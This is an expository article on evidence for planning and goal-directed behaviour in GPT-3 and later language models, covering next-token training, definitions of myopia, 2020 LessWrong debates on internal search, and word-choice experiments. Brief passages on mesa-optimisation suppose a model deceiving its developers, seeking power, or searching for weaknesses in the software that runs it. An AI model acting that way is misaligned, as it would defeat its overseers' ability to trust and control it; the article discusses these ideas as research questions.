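# Evidence of planning and goal-directed behaviour in language models since GPT-3

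## Next-token prediction and what counts as planning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, could write short news articles that human judges had difficulty telling from articles by people. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, and it wrote the articles one word or piece of a word at a time. Yet its sentences usually reach a coherent end, as if they had been planned. Researchers have argued ever since about why. GPT-3 and its successors may represent later words internally and choose earlier words that lead to them, or learned associations with the words already written may be enough. A related dispute is whether any of these models pursue goals.

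### How GPT-3 writes

GPT-3 reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called a hidden state. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), 96 layers, and hidden states of 12,288 numbers. That comes to about 1.2 million numbers per token, and if GPT-3 had any plans it did not write out, they were somewhere in those numbers.

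Information moves between positions through attention. At each layer, the computation at one position can use the hidden states at earlier positions, but a mask blocks it from using later ones. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the hidden states at "is" can draw on "financial" and "records", while those at "financial" cannot draw on "records". GPT-3 can attend over at most 2,048 tokens. A single run through all the layers, called a forward pass, ends with the network turning the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

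A simple procedure outside the network then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass. The network cannot remove a token once it has been added, but it can still use the hidden states from earlier positions, so the result of a computation at "is" remains available two or three tokens later.

In a language model, chance enters only when the sampling procedure draws a token, which limits what an unwritten plan can be. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (Newgas, 2026) compares the model to a spy who must drive like a local. The spy could pick a distant city at random, keep it in mind and choose every turn to get there. A language model cannot make a hidden random choice like this, so any unwritten plan has to follow from the text so far. Where two endings are equally likely, the plan would have to cover both.

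Training uses existing text, so the correct next token is already known. In "The cat sat on the mat", the model should predict "sat" after "The cat" and "on" after "The cat sat". The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 1.39 when $p$ is 0.25 and about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5. Next-token training adjusts the parameters to lower the sum of these losses over all positions. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books.

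During this training the model always continues from the true text, never from its own output. If it favours "slept" after "The cat", the next prediction still starts from "The cat sat". Researchers call this teacher forcing, and it removes one possible reason to look ahead. Caspar Oesterheld illustrated this in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer janus. In his example, a model must predict two successive Fibonacci numbers, 55 and then 89, but the part that makes the later prediction is too weak to work out 89 unaided. The model could write the earlier number as 55.0000000000034, so that the later part can read off the 34 it has to add to 55. Under teacher forcing this doesn't help, because the later prediction starts from the true "55" whatever the model wrote, and the extra digits only increase the loss.

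None of this establishes what the trained network computes to make a prediction. Scott Alexander makes this point by analogy in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. The analogy counts against inferring from the training task that a model cannot plan, but it is not evidence that a model does plan.

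### What outsiders could examine

There is no direct evidence about GPT-3's hidden states because OpenAI never published the model's weights, the parameter values needed to run it. On 11 June 2020, the company opened an interface that let approved users send text to the model and receive text back. In *OpenAI API*, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models: sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run models this large, and the company could cut off anyone who misused them.

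Users could also see some of the token probabilities, which, unlike the text alone, show how close the model came to writing something else. *Testing for steering behaviour in fine-tuned LLMs* (Murphy and Kinniment, 2022) used them to compare how strongly GPT-3 favoured one answer letter over another across more than a thousand prompts. But probabilities are still outputs, and Murphy and Kinniment acknowledged that they could not say which rule a model was following without examining its internal workings. Brown and colleagues had the weights but still listed among GPT-3's limitations that its decisions are not easily interpretable.

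Outside researchers can no longer rerun GPT-3 experiments, so they have only the results they recorded while the model was on sale. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company shut down the original models, sold as ada, babbage, curie and davinci, on 4 January 2024. Microsoft gave customers with existing GPT-3 deployments on its cloud until 14 June 2024, according to its page *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. OpenAI's replacement base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, had a shutdown date of 28 September 2026.

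Evidence about GPT-3's internals therefore comes from other models, either those whose weights anyone can download or those that a company has examined in-house. The closest open relative is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Brown and colleagues reused its architecture for GPT-3 with a change to the attention pattern, but the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. Newer open models are more capable, but they have often had further training that GPT-3 never had. Finding a mechanism in any of these models makes a similar one in GPT-3 more plausible but doesn't show that it exists.

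### Planning in one sentence

In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant," the writer has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing the noun, but the right choice depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built experiments on sentences of this kind in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The example also distinguishes the main terms in this section.

Forward planning means that, after reading "is", the network holds a representation of "accountant" that causes it to write "accountant" two tokens later. Backward planning means that the same representation causes it to write "an" rather than "a", so that "accountant" will fit. Latent planning combines the two in the hidden states, with no plan written in the text. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call it implicit planning in *What's the Plan?*. In explicit planning, the model first writes out its plan,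 such as "the job is accountant, which begins with a vowel, so the article is *an*", and then writes the sentence.

A model that relied on surface pattern matching would complete the same sentence using only learned associations with the preceding words. At its simplest, this means picking the more common article. "A" is much more frequent than "an" in English, so the model writes "a" and then has to continue with "bookkeeper" or make the error "a accountant". The smallest models that Hanna and Ameisen tested always predicted "a". A model that has learned more associations does better. If phrases about financial records often preceded "an" in the training text, that link alone can favour "an", even if the network has no representation of "accountant".

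This is why the question is hard to settle from outputs. Suppose the only two plausible endings are "accountant", with probability 0.7, and "bookkeeper", with probability 0.3. The best prediction then gives "an" a probability of 0.7. A network could reach that figure by representing both nouns and adding up the probabilities of those that begin with a vowel, or by having learned how often "an" follows such phrases.

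Evidence from a model's internal states must be causal to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe (a small model trained to read facts out of hidden states) could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task needs no planning. In another of their examples, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would count as forward planning. It would count as backward planning only if the representation also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

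Maar and colleagues define forward planning more loosely, requiring only that an earlier hidden state encode properties of a later word. They keep the causal requirement for what they call successful planning. The stricter definition is better for weighing evidence, because a hidden state can encode information that the network never uses. Even strict latent planning is a modest ability, since the planned word can be just two tokens away and the network need not compare different ways of reaching it.

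### Three senses of "myopic"

Writers on AI safety call a system myopic when it focuses only on the next step, which for a language model means the next token. They have applied the word to three different properties, and some of their disagreements are due entirely to this difference in usage.

**Myopic in what it represents.** The writer Gwern, commenting on Murphy and Kinniment's post, used "myopic" for a model that represents the next token and nothing after it. Such a model could do no better than guess between "a" and "an" from their overall frequencies. A network that represents "accountant" while choosing the article is not myopic in this sense. Gwern thought GPT-3 wasn't either, a view that grew out of arguments from 2020.

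Murphy and Kinniment used "myopic" in a different sense, for a model whose computation all serves to lower the loss on the immediate next token, however much of the future it represents. A network that represents "accountant" in order to get "an" right is myopic in this sense, as one of the two told Gwern in a reply. A non-myopic model would accept a worse prediction now in exchange for better ones later. In their example, "this" comes before ordinary English words 9,999 times in the training text and once before a strange symbol followed by a long run of the letter "a". A model that wrote the symbol more often than one time in 10,000, because the run of a's is so easy to predict, would be non-myopic. Next-token training doesn't reward this, because under teacher forcing the model's choice never changes the text that follows.

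**Myopic in how it was trained.** Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, define myopia by the loss that each forward pass answers for. Write $\ell_i$ for the expected loss at position $i$ in a text of $n$ positions. Training minimises

$$\ell = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n .$$

Later positions read the hidden states at position $i$, so those states affect $\ell_i$ and the later losses $\ell_{i+1}$, $\ell_{i+2}$ and so on. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at position $i$ to lower all of these losses, whereas in a myopic model the forward pass at position $i$ optimises $\ell_i$ alone. GPT-3 was trained in the ordinary way, so its hidden state at "records" could come to carry information that helps predict "accountant" three tokens later, even if that information didn't help predict "is".

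This last point complicates Murphy and Kinniment's view that next-token training offers no obvious incentive for non-myopia. A network has limited room in its hidden states, so janus argues that ordinary training will sometimes lead it to give up a little accuracy on the present token to prepare for harder ones ahead. janus also argues that this training gives the model no reason to choose tokens that make the rest of the text easier to predict. Both claims can be true because training can favour preparation inside the hidden states without favouring attempts to steer the text.

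### Planning without goals

Goal-directed behaviour is choosing actions because they lead to an outcome, and changing them when the way to reach that outcome changes. For example, if a program is trying to book a train ticket and the website is down, its behaviour is goal-directed if it telephones the station instead, but not if it keeps pressing a button that doesn't work.

A network can plan the phrase "an accountant" without pursuing it as a goal. It represents "accountant" because the preceding words make that noun likely. If "handles financial records" is replaced with "flies passenger planes", a representation of "pilot" should take its place, and the network need not do anything to restore "accountant". Brown and colleagues drew a similar distinction when discussing GPT-3's limitations. They suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking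 "goal-directed actions" than as "just making predictions".

Text full of goals is also weak evidence that the model itself has goals. A model that continues a story about an ambitious minister will write ambitious schemes because such stories contain them. janus observes that these actions are aimed at gaining power for the simulated character, not for the model simulating it. Attributing a goal to the model would require evidence that it pursues the same outcome across different characters and prompts, and changes its methods as obstacles appear.

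Later models are a harder case because their developers go beyond next-token training. In reinforcement learning, as Newgas describes it, the model writes a complete response, the whole response receives a score, and training makes similar responses more or less likely depending on that score. Training can therefore reinforce early tokens for what they lead to, which teacher forcing could not do. Goal-directed behaviour in a 2026 chatbot may come from this later training, in which case it is weak evidence about GPT-3.

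## The theoretical case for and against looking ahead

The argument over whether GPT-3 plans began within two months of the model's announcement, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Almost none of the participants could look inside the model, so they reasoned from how OpenAI had trained it. Few denied that a model predicts better if it uses clues in the text so far about later words. They disagreed about how a network would do this, particularly whether it would search through possible continuations as a chess program searches through moves.

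### Stories and dead ends

In July 2020 the pseudonymous writer orthonormal published *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, which treated planning as a plausible next stage for GPT models. Orthonormal wrote that GPT-3 produced better fiction than GPT-2 because it kept track of the plot and its events made sense, but that it couldn't "plan its way to a satisfying resolution". Orthonormal thought it would be somewhat surprising if GPT-4 had the same weakness.

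orthonormal also granted that GPT-3 might only be avoiding words that lead to dead ends, and asked whether that differs from planning. It can. Almost nothing rhymes with "orange", so a poet who ends the first line of a couplet with it will struggle to finish the second. A model could avoid the word by working out what would have to rhyme with it. It could also avoid it because poets rarely end lines that way, in which case the poets looked ahead and the model learned the result.

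The difference should appear when the rhyme scheme changes. If only the second and fourth lines of a verse rhyme, the third can end in "orange". A model that works out which lines have to rhyme can use the word there, while a model that has only learned not to end lines with "orange" will still avoid it.

Good writing alone therefore doesn't settle whether models look ahead. Gwern later argued that if GPT-3 inferred nothing about future tokens, it would repeatedly begin sentences that were hard to finish, and sometimes impossible to finish grammatically. *Anticipation in LLMs* describes the same intuition about poetry, where a poet who hasn't prepared a rhyme may have to settle for a word that doesn't fit. It also takes seriously the possibility that models never anticipate, in which case GPT-4 would show how far a very constrained kind of reasoning can go.

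### What the next word is worth

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that training rewards looking ahead "very frequently, perhaps universally", and gave the choice between "a" and "an" as an example.

Take "Someone who handles financial records is" again, and assume that an indefinite article comes next. Suppose the word after the article is "accountant" with probability 0.65, "auditor" with 0.15, "bookkeeper" with 0.15 and "clerk" with 0.05. These figures are only illustrative. The probability of "an" is the sum of the probabilities of the words that take it:

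$$P(\text{an}) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,v(w) = 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80,$$

where $v(w)$ is 1 if the word $w$ takes "an" and 0 if it takes "a".

Now compare two predictions. If a model gives "an" a probability of $q$, its expected loss on the article is

$$L(q) = -0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q).$$

A model that uses the sum sets $q$ to 0.80 and has an expected loss of about 0.50 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A model that uses only the overall frequency of "an" might set $q$ to 0.12, another illustrative figure, and its expected loss is about 1.72 nats. Using the information about the noun lowers the expected loss by 1.22 nats, and setting $q$ to 0.80 gives the lowest expected loss possible.

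That is a large reduction in loss on one token, but training adds up the losses over all tokens. If such a choice came up once every thousand tokens, the average reduction would be about 0.0012 nats per token, and the network might lower its loss more by using the same parameters for something else. The benefit of looking ahead therefore depends on how often such choices arise. Byrnes thought that many sentences, perhaps most, require some idea of how the rest of the sentence will go, and that the same is true of paragraphs.

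Yet the calculation doesn't prove that a network represents "accountant" before it writes "an". The expected loss depends only on $q$, so it is 0.50 nats both for a network that adds up the probabilities of possible nouns and for one that has learned how often "an" follows such phrases, and training on this sentence doesn't favour either.

There is still some reason to expect a network to represent the noun before it predicts the article. A direct link from "financial records" to "an" doesn't help it predict "an" after "Someone who designs buildings is", so a network that relies on such links needs a separate one for each description. A network that identifies the noun can apply one rule about vowels to every description, and it has to predict the noun soon anyway. This reason applies only if the network has enough capacity to identify the noun early, and it is weaker for phrases common enough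 to learn one by one.

Finding a component that controls the choice between "a" and "an" may reveal little about how the network made that choice. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* reports that a single neuron in GPT-2 Large is crucial for predicting "an", and that the neuron's weights align with the vector the model uses to represent that token. This explains how the network raises the probability of "an" at the last step, but the post does not fully answer whether an expected noun or a familiar phrase activated the neuron.

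### Maxwell's case for internal search

Later in 2020, John Maxwell's LessWrong post *Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this* made the bolder claim that training would push GPT towards running something like beam search inside the network.

Programmers normally run beam search, a procedure for choosing text, outside the model. The simplest alternative is greedy selection, which takes the most probable word at each step and can run into a dead end. Maxwell's example was a poem about cheeses in rhyming couplets. Its third line begins "Cheddar is", and the obvious next word is "orange", which is hard to rhyme.

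Suppose the model gives "orange" a probability of 0.40, but a good rhyming line after it has a probability of only 0.001, so the two together have a probability of 0.0004. If "marigold" has a probability of 0.02 and a good rhyming line after it has 0.05, that pair has a probability of 0.001, which is 2.5 times as high. Greedy selection misses the "marigold" pair because it considers only the next token. Beam search extends several partial continuations at each step, keeps a fixed number of the most probable and discards the rest, so it finds the pair if "marigold" stays among the candidates it keeps. It has to discard most continuations because GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens to choose from, which gives 2.5 billion possible continuations after just two tokens.

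Maxwell then imagined a second model built from the ordinary one. It runs beam search using the ordinary model, takes the first words of the continuations it finds, and averages those results with the ordinary model's own prediction. Maxwell supposed that the training text contained a version of the poem in which the next word is "marigold". The second model gives that word a higher probability than the ordinary model does, and training on that line also raises the ordinary model's probability for it. Maxwell concluded that training moves the network towards the sort of computation the second model performs.

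The last step needs more support, because training moves the network towards the second model's prediction, and many computations can produce that prediction. For example, Maxwell acknowledged that the network might more easily learn which words are easy to rhyme.

Beam search is also poorly suited to prediction, because it looks for the most probable continuations, whereas the probability of "an" is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that begin with it. Suppose "an accountant" has a probability of 0.3 and seven jobs that take "a" have 0.1 each. The most probable single continuation begins with "an", but the right probability for "an" is only 0.3. A network that relied only on the most probable continuation would do worse than one that had learned the frequency of "an". Maxwell also considered another way to look ahead, which was to draw a sample from all possible continuations.

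Maxwell also argued from GPT-3's architecture. Many search methods improve a candidate answer over a long series of steps, but a forward pass can perform only as many sequential steps as the model has layers. Beam search needs fewer because a network can extend several continuations at once. Maxwell thought attention suits this because it can pick out whatever scores highly on some criterion and pass it on. The number of layers still limits how far ahead such a search could reach. Subbarao Kambhampati later based his case against planning in language models on this fixed amount of computation per token.

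Maxwell's other piece of evidence was weak. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 didn't offer beam search, and Maxwell suggested that the company might have tried it and found no benefit because GPT-3 was already looking ahead internally. Several commenters explained the omission more simply: beam search works for short tasks with something like a right answer, such as translation, but makes models repeat themselves in open-ended writing. People don't write by choosing the most probable words, so searching for the most probable text produces something unlike human writing.

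The post proposed a useful test, to build the second model from GPT-2 and see whether it assigned higher probabilities to real text. A positive result would show that this kind of lookahead could improve prediction, but not whether the network had learned to do it.

### Text as weather

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted that looking ahead would help much, arguing that predicting text is like predicting the weather, where even the best possible forecast quickly gets worse as it reaches further ahead. If a model had a 50% chance of predicting each next word correctly, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of predicting all of the next ten.

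nostalgebraist gave two reasons why text should behave this way. People write to tell readers something they couldn't have worked out from the first part of the text, or they would have stopped there. And a language model doesn't know who is writing. Even a perfect understanding of every possible author would leave it unsure which of them had produced the words so far. In the cheese poem, "orange" would be the right guess if the author were demonstrating a bad rhyme.

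The two then argued about whether a byline would help. nostalgebraist's reply included the title of Maxwell's post and Maxwell's name, to show that a model can only treat a byline as more text that may be false. Maxwell answered that a name still makes one author much more likely than the others, and that if people can judge whether a byline is genuine, a model could in principle do the same. Maxwell was right on this point, because a clue can improve a prediction without being certain.

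Maxwell's main reply to the weather comparison was similarly that lookahead doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it slightly improves the next prediction. Nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular day six months from now, but anyone can predict that January in Stockholm will be colder than July. In the same way, a model may be unable to predict the exact words ahead but still predict that a rhyme is due or that the coming noun probably begins with a vowel.

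Looking one or two words ahead might also lead to looking further. Maxwell suggested that, in some kinds of network, a small change could turn a program that looks a short way ahead into one that looks a long way ahead. But both writers thought this was unlikely for GPT-3's architecture, so it is harder to argue from "an accountant" to planning the plot of a story.

nostalgebraist also drew a contrast with chess and Go. A player of those games looks for the best move, whereas a language model has to guess what an author will do next. The contrast is less sharp when the author plans. In another exchange about GPT-3, a commenter pointed out that next-token training has no built-in pressure to accept a loss now for a gain later, but that human writers do weigh what comes later, and a model trained to imitate them has to match the results. The clearest case would be a model trained to predict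 the moves of a chess program that searches. Such a model would have a reason to do some searching of its own, even if it never tried to win.

### The optimal predictor

The commenter capybaralet raised a more basic objection to Maxwell, arguing that beam search can add nothing if GPT-3 already has the probability of each next token exactly right.

The principle behind this, conservation of expected evidence, is that a forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning more. In the accountant sentence, learning the noun would move the probability of "an" to 1 in 80 per cent of cases and to 0 in the other 20 per cent. The average is 0.80, which an optimal predictor already assigns to "an".

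Maxwell replied that nothing can improve a perfect predictor, but that real networks are not perfect during or after training. Suppose that partway through training, a network still gives "an" a probability of 0.12, its general rate, although it can already predict from the same words that the sentence is probably about an accountant or an auditor. Using that prediction as well would bring the probability of "an" close to 0.80. Looking ahead would therefore improve the network's predictions, and training favours changes that produce such improvements.

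capybaralet had in fact allowed for this, writing that a network might sometimes need an approximation to beam search to estimate the right probability in one forward pass. The objection shows that search adds nothing once the prediction is right. It doesn't say how the network got the prediction right in the first place.

nostalgebraist pressed the point from the other side. To say that a network takes account of later words by searching is to picture two parts: a good predictor that ignores what comes later, and a search procedure that uses it. Why would training divide the work that way, when the search would take many parameters and bring only a small benefit? The predictor could simply absorb the information as it learned. Maxwell had no direct answer to this, and it remains the best reason to doubt that GPT-3 ran a separate search.

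### Looking ahead without search

Byrnes thought that GPT-3 looked ahead "in effect", but probably without beam search. On his account, the network uses concepts that extend over many tokens. For example, it might represent that the text is in the middle of an idiom, or that the sentence has a certain cadence or conveys a certain idea. Training encourages the network both to find the right concept for the current point in the text and to choose a word that suits that concept.

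A network can complete "a stitch in time saves nine" from its first half without comparing other endings. If its representation of the whole proverb causes it to write "saves" and then "nine", it has planned forward without search. Choosing "an" because "accountant" will come next is backward planning, which doesn't require search either. Much of the 2020 argument was about whether GPT-3 searches, but a model that doesn't search could still plan in these more modest ways.

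Byrnes did suggest that GPT might consider several possibilities in parallel, such as whether a sentence will turn into a question or whether a story will end happily, and then choose the next word that best fits the most likely one. He asked Maxwell whether that would count as the kind of search the post described. Maxwell replied that it was a matter of degree, and that what mattered was whether the network could use the same ability on other kinds of problem.

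### Heuristics and general search

Maxwell was concerned about safety. The word "mesa-optimize" in the post's title comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective the system represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches for parameters that lower the loss. If the resulting model is also an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the second optimiser sits below the first. The danger is that the model's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

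Maxwell contrasted search of this kind with learned heuristics, rules of thumb that work in a particular area. Knowing which words are easy to rhyme, for example, improves a model's poems but doesn't help it plan a robbery or win at chess. General search works on any problem for which the model can describe the options and judge the results.

Maxwell used chess puzzles to illustrate how a model might acquire the ability to search. Suppose the training text includes positions in which black must win in six moves against the best defence. A network that could search would predict the solutions better, so training would favour search. The network might then use the same ability for other purposes, such as finding the idea that scores highest on some quality that happens to correlate with harm. Maxwell even imagined a model searching for weaknesses in the software that runs it. Byrnes agreed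 that a model trained on text might apply its methods to practical questions, such as how to fix an oil leak, but he didn't think GPT-3 could develop the understanding of its own situation that such an attack would need.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argues that training is more likely to produce general search in varied environments. Without search, training must find heuristics in advance that work for every case. A model that searches can work out the best action for the case in front of it, even one unlike anything in training. Text is varied, so this argument is the strongest reason to take Maxwell's worry seriously.

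*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues the opposite. Gradient descent doesn't strongly favour programs with short descriptions, which weakens the common argument that training will find search because a search procedure with a simple goal can be described briefly. Training also works with a fixed amount of computation and memory, which search uses inefficiently. The post acknowledges that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent tends to produce. Heuristics seem more likely than search in GPT-3, which had to use the same amount of computation on every token of ordinary prose. Later systems that reason at length before they answer can use much more computation on a problem, but they do much of that work in written text, so their success is poor evidence of hidden search in GPT-3.

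Maxwell proposed removing the incentive altogether. One option was to train models the way Google trained BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides and so has less need to guess what comes next. Another was to skip any training step that would move the model towards the predictions it would make with beam search. A commenter who worked on language models doubted this would work, arguing that any training that rewards better predictions will encourage some kind of lookahead, and that a network prevented from learning one kind would probably learn another.

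In reply, Maxwell suggested an experiment that could separate search from heuristics more cleanly than poems or stories can. Researchers would train a network of GPT's design on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. They would choose maps on which going to the nearest city each time leads to a bad route, and train the network to write out the best route one city at a time. The first city would be right only if it suited the rest of the route, and with enough irregular maps there would be few heuristics to learn. Outsiders could train a small network this way, but they couldn't retrain GPT-3, so they had to look for signs of planning in the words it produced.

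## Tests of GPT-3's word choices

One of the first tests came out of the 2020 argument. After Byrnes gave the choice between "a" and "an" as an example of looking ahead, another LessWrong commenter used the idea to test GPT-3 and posted the details to Reddit. The commenter said on LessWrong that the experiment showed GPT-3 "probably does do lookahead", then posted a second version meant to improve the logic of the first. The LessWrong comments include no prompts or probabilities, so on their own they are weak evidence.

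### The tiger and the orangutan

Gwern ran a similar test in late 2022 and described it in a comment on Murphy and Kinniment's post about myopia. The test used two prompts about a zoo. In the first, the next exhibit is "a fierce predator from India, colored orange", and the prompt stops just before the article, at "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 favoured "a", the correct article for "tiger". When Gwern supplied "an" instead, GPT-3 continued with "Indian tiger", but it still gave "an" a low probability.

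The second prompt described "a clever great ape from Indonesia", also coloured orange. Gwern expected the split between "a" and "an" to be about 95:5, his rough figure for English in general, if the description had no effect, and about 5:95 if GPT-3 had identified the animal as an orangutan. The actual split was about 55:45, and GPT-3 wrote "orangutan" after either article.

Gwern's explanation was that people are unsure which article to use. "An orangutan" seems correct, but a web search also found plenty of uses of "a orangutan", including some from National Geographic, the World Wildlife Fund and Wikipedia, sources he thought would carry extra weight in GPT-3's training text. On this account GPT-3 had identified the animal and was reproducing people's uncertainty about the article. Gwern found it hard to explain the results unless GPT-3 inferred the animal's name before choosing the article.

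The tiger result does little to support this, because a model that knew nothing about the animal would also favour "a". "Indian tiger" looks more like planning, since the adjective suits "an" and leads to "tiger", though the prompt had already mentioned India, and "Indian" is an obvious word after "an" in a sentence about an animal from there.

The orangutan result is better evidence. Going from Gwern's 5 per cent to 45 per cent multiplies the odds of "an" by about 15, so GPT-3 was not simply using the two articles' overall frequencies. Something in the second prompt made "an" more likely, though GPT-3 need not have represented "orangutan" for this to happen.

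Gwern's explanation of the even split also needs more support. For usage alone to produce 55:45, "a orangutan" would have to be slightly more common than "an orangutan" in the relevant text, and finding many examples of the mistake in a search doesn't show that most people make it. GPT-3 may also have given "a" some of its probability because an adjective could follow, as in "a large orangutan", or a different animal. The probability of each possible word after "a" would help distinguish these explanations, but Gwern didn't report it.

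GPT-3 may instead have chosen the article using only a loose association between phrases like "great ape" and "an". Its probability for "an" would then fall somewhere between the word's overall frequency and the correct probability. One forward pass later, it would work out from the description that the animal was an orangutan and write "orangutan" even if the word didn't fit the article already written. A network that used "orangutan" to choose the article should rarely write "a orangutan", unless it had learned the mistake from people. GPT-3 wrote "orangutan" after both articles. This shows that it could identify the animal, but not that it did so before choosing the article.

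Gwern acknowledged a related weakness, that the wording of the two prompts differed too much. He suggested that a phrase such as "colored orange" might favour "a" through simple word statistics, without any inference about a tiger. That phrase appears in both prompts, so it can't explain the difference, but "clever great ape" appears in only one and might. The recent release of ChatGPT had also overloaded OpenAI's website, and he needed more than five attempts for each completion that worked.

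The comment also doesn't specify which version of GPT-3 produced the results. Murphy took it to be the base model, which had only next-token training, but by then OpenAI also offered versions with further training on whole responses. If Gwern used one of those, the results are weaker evidence of what next-token training alone produces.

### Whether the articles refute myopia

A commenter called Arthur asked why this counted against myopia, when a model trained only to predict the next token would do the same thing. Gwern replied that he defined a myopic model as one that represents only the next token. The token after "is" cannot be "tiger" or "orangutan", since that would be ungrammatical, so a model that considers either word at that point is looking further ahead.

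Kinniment replied that she and Murphy had used a different definition, under which a myopic model can represent later words as long as it does so to predict the next token. Murphy was more sympathetic to the experiment. He agreed that it was evidence that GPT-3 inferred something about later tokens, but pointed out that inferring "orangutan" helps the model predict "an". The experiment doesn't show the model accepting a worse prediction of "an" to do better on "orangutan".

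Murphy cared about this difference because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as power and resources. He thought it at least plausible that this idea doesn't apply to a model that looks ahead only to improve its next prediction. It might apply to a model that gives up accuracy now for an advantage later, and a larger model trained in a similar way might learn to deceive its developers. He added that even a myopic model could simulate a character who seeks power.

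Both sides were right by their own definitions. To test for myopia in Kinniment's sense, researchers would have to know the best possible prediction and check whether the model departs from it for the sake of later tokens. For example, suppose "an" has a true probability of 0.8 in some sentence, but the text after "a" is much easier to predict. A model that consistently gave "an" only 0.6 in such cases because the text after "a" was easier would be sacrificing accuracy on the article. Gwern had no independent figure for the right probability of "an", so his test couldn't detect this.

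Adly, another commenter on the post *Steering Behaviour*, doubted that the dispute had much to do with safety, and argued that myopia within a sentence is "more like a compelling metaphor than a useful technical concept". Running beam search on a model's outputs would remove almost all of this myopia, but Adly found it hard to believe that doing so would make the model meaningfully more or less dangerous. The objection is a good one, because choosing an article to suit the noun that follows it is very weak evidence of whether a model would pursue an outcome over hours or days.

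### The angry turtle

The essay *Anticipation in LLMs*, written after GPT-4's release in March 2023, took up the same question with harder tasks. Its author defined anticipation as reasoning about possible continuations in order to predict the next token, and thought one clear example would be enough to show that LLMs do this. The author looked for one in GPT-3 and GPT-4 but found none.

The most promising candidate was a poem by GPT-3 about an angry turtle. Its last couplet rhymes "true" with "you", and the final line is "If you take the time, he'll be friends with you". GPT-3 seems to have prepared the rhyme. Most words that rhyme with "true", such as "hue", "stew" and "queue", would sound odd after "with". The line also opens by addressing the reader for the first time in the poem, which makes the final "you" feel natural.

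But the essay also offers an explanation that doesn't involve anticipation. In poems, a line ending in "true" is often followed by one ending in "you", and lines that end in "you" tend to contain certain other words. A model could learn to write those words after "true" without representing the rhyme they lead to. Each word would make the next more likely, and after "with", "you" would be the obvious way to finish. The essay suggests that a model might write this sort of line even if the second word of every rhyme were missing from its training text.

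The author found some evidence for the second explanation in the poem's opening, where the turtle sulks in his "shell" and is in such a bad mood that he "cannot tell" the cause. "Shell" suits a turtle, but "tell" shifts the poem from the turtle's anger to its unknown cause. The author thought that in rhymes by both GPT-3 and GPT-4, the second word typically fitted the subject less well than the first or didn't quite rhyme. A poet who considers both words together should be able to avoid this.

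If the pattern holds, it suggests that the models didn't choose the rhyming pair before writing the first line. They could still have planned the second line. After writing "true", GPT-3 might have chosen "you" before it wrote "If", then picked words that led there. People who improvise verse often work this way, and their second rhyme can also fit less well. The essay doesn't distinguish this from writing the second line without a plan, and the poem can't either, because a reader sees only the finished lines. Researchers later changed the planned rhyme inside other models to see whether the rest of the line changed too.

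### Tasks that need the ending first

The essay's other tasks have answers that are plainly right or wrong, and in both of them the first words of the answer depend on the last. One is a puzzle about functions. The prompt defines $f$ as squaring a number, $g$ as adding 2 and $h$ as multiplying by 3, and sets $x$ to 4. It shows that 324 equals $f(h(g(x)))$ and asks for a similar expression equal to 50. If the answer uses each function once, there are six possibilities:

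| Expression | Steps from 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $f(g(h(x)))$ | 12, 14, 196 | 196 |
| $f(h(g(x)))$ | 6, 18, 324 | 324 |
| $g(f(h(x)))$ | 12, 144, 146 | 146 |
| $g(h(f(x)))$ | 16, 48, 50 | 50 |
| $h(f(g(x)))$ | 6, 36, 108 | 108 |
| $h(g(f(x)))$ | 16, 18, 54 | 54 |

The task is hard because people write the outermost function first but apply it last. To start with the right letter, $g$, for the right reason, a model must already have worked out that the other two functions turn 4 into 48. GPT-4 instead answered $f(g(h(x)))$. When asked separately for the value of that expression, it correctly gave 196, so it could do the arithmetic once it had the expression. The author concluded that GPT-4 had chosen the outermost function without considering what would go inside it. It may also have been copying the example, which begins with $f$ too.

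The second task was to put scrambled words in order. GPT-4 reliably failed on "broke he saw the", which should become "he broke the saw". It tended to use "saw" as a verb, which left only "broke" to follow "he saw the". "He saw the broke" could make sense, for example in a passage about the poor, but the author doubted that GPT-4 was using "broke" in that sense. The scrambled order didn't seem to cause the error, since GPT-4 gave the same answer to "broke he the saw".

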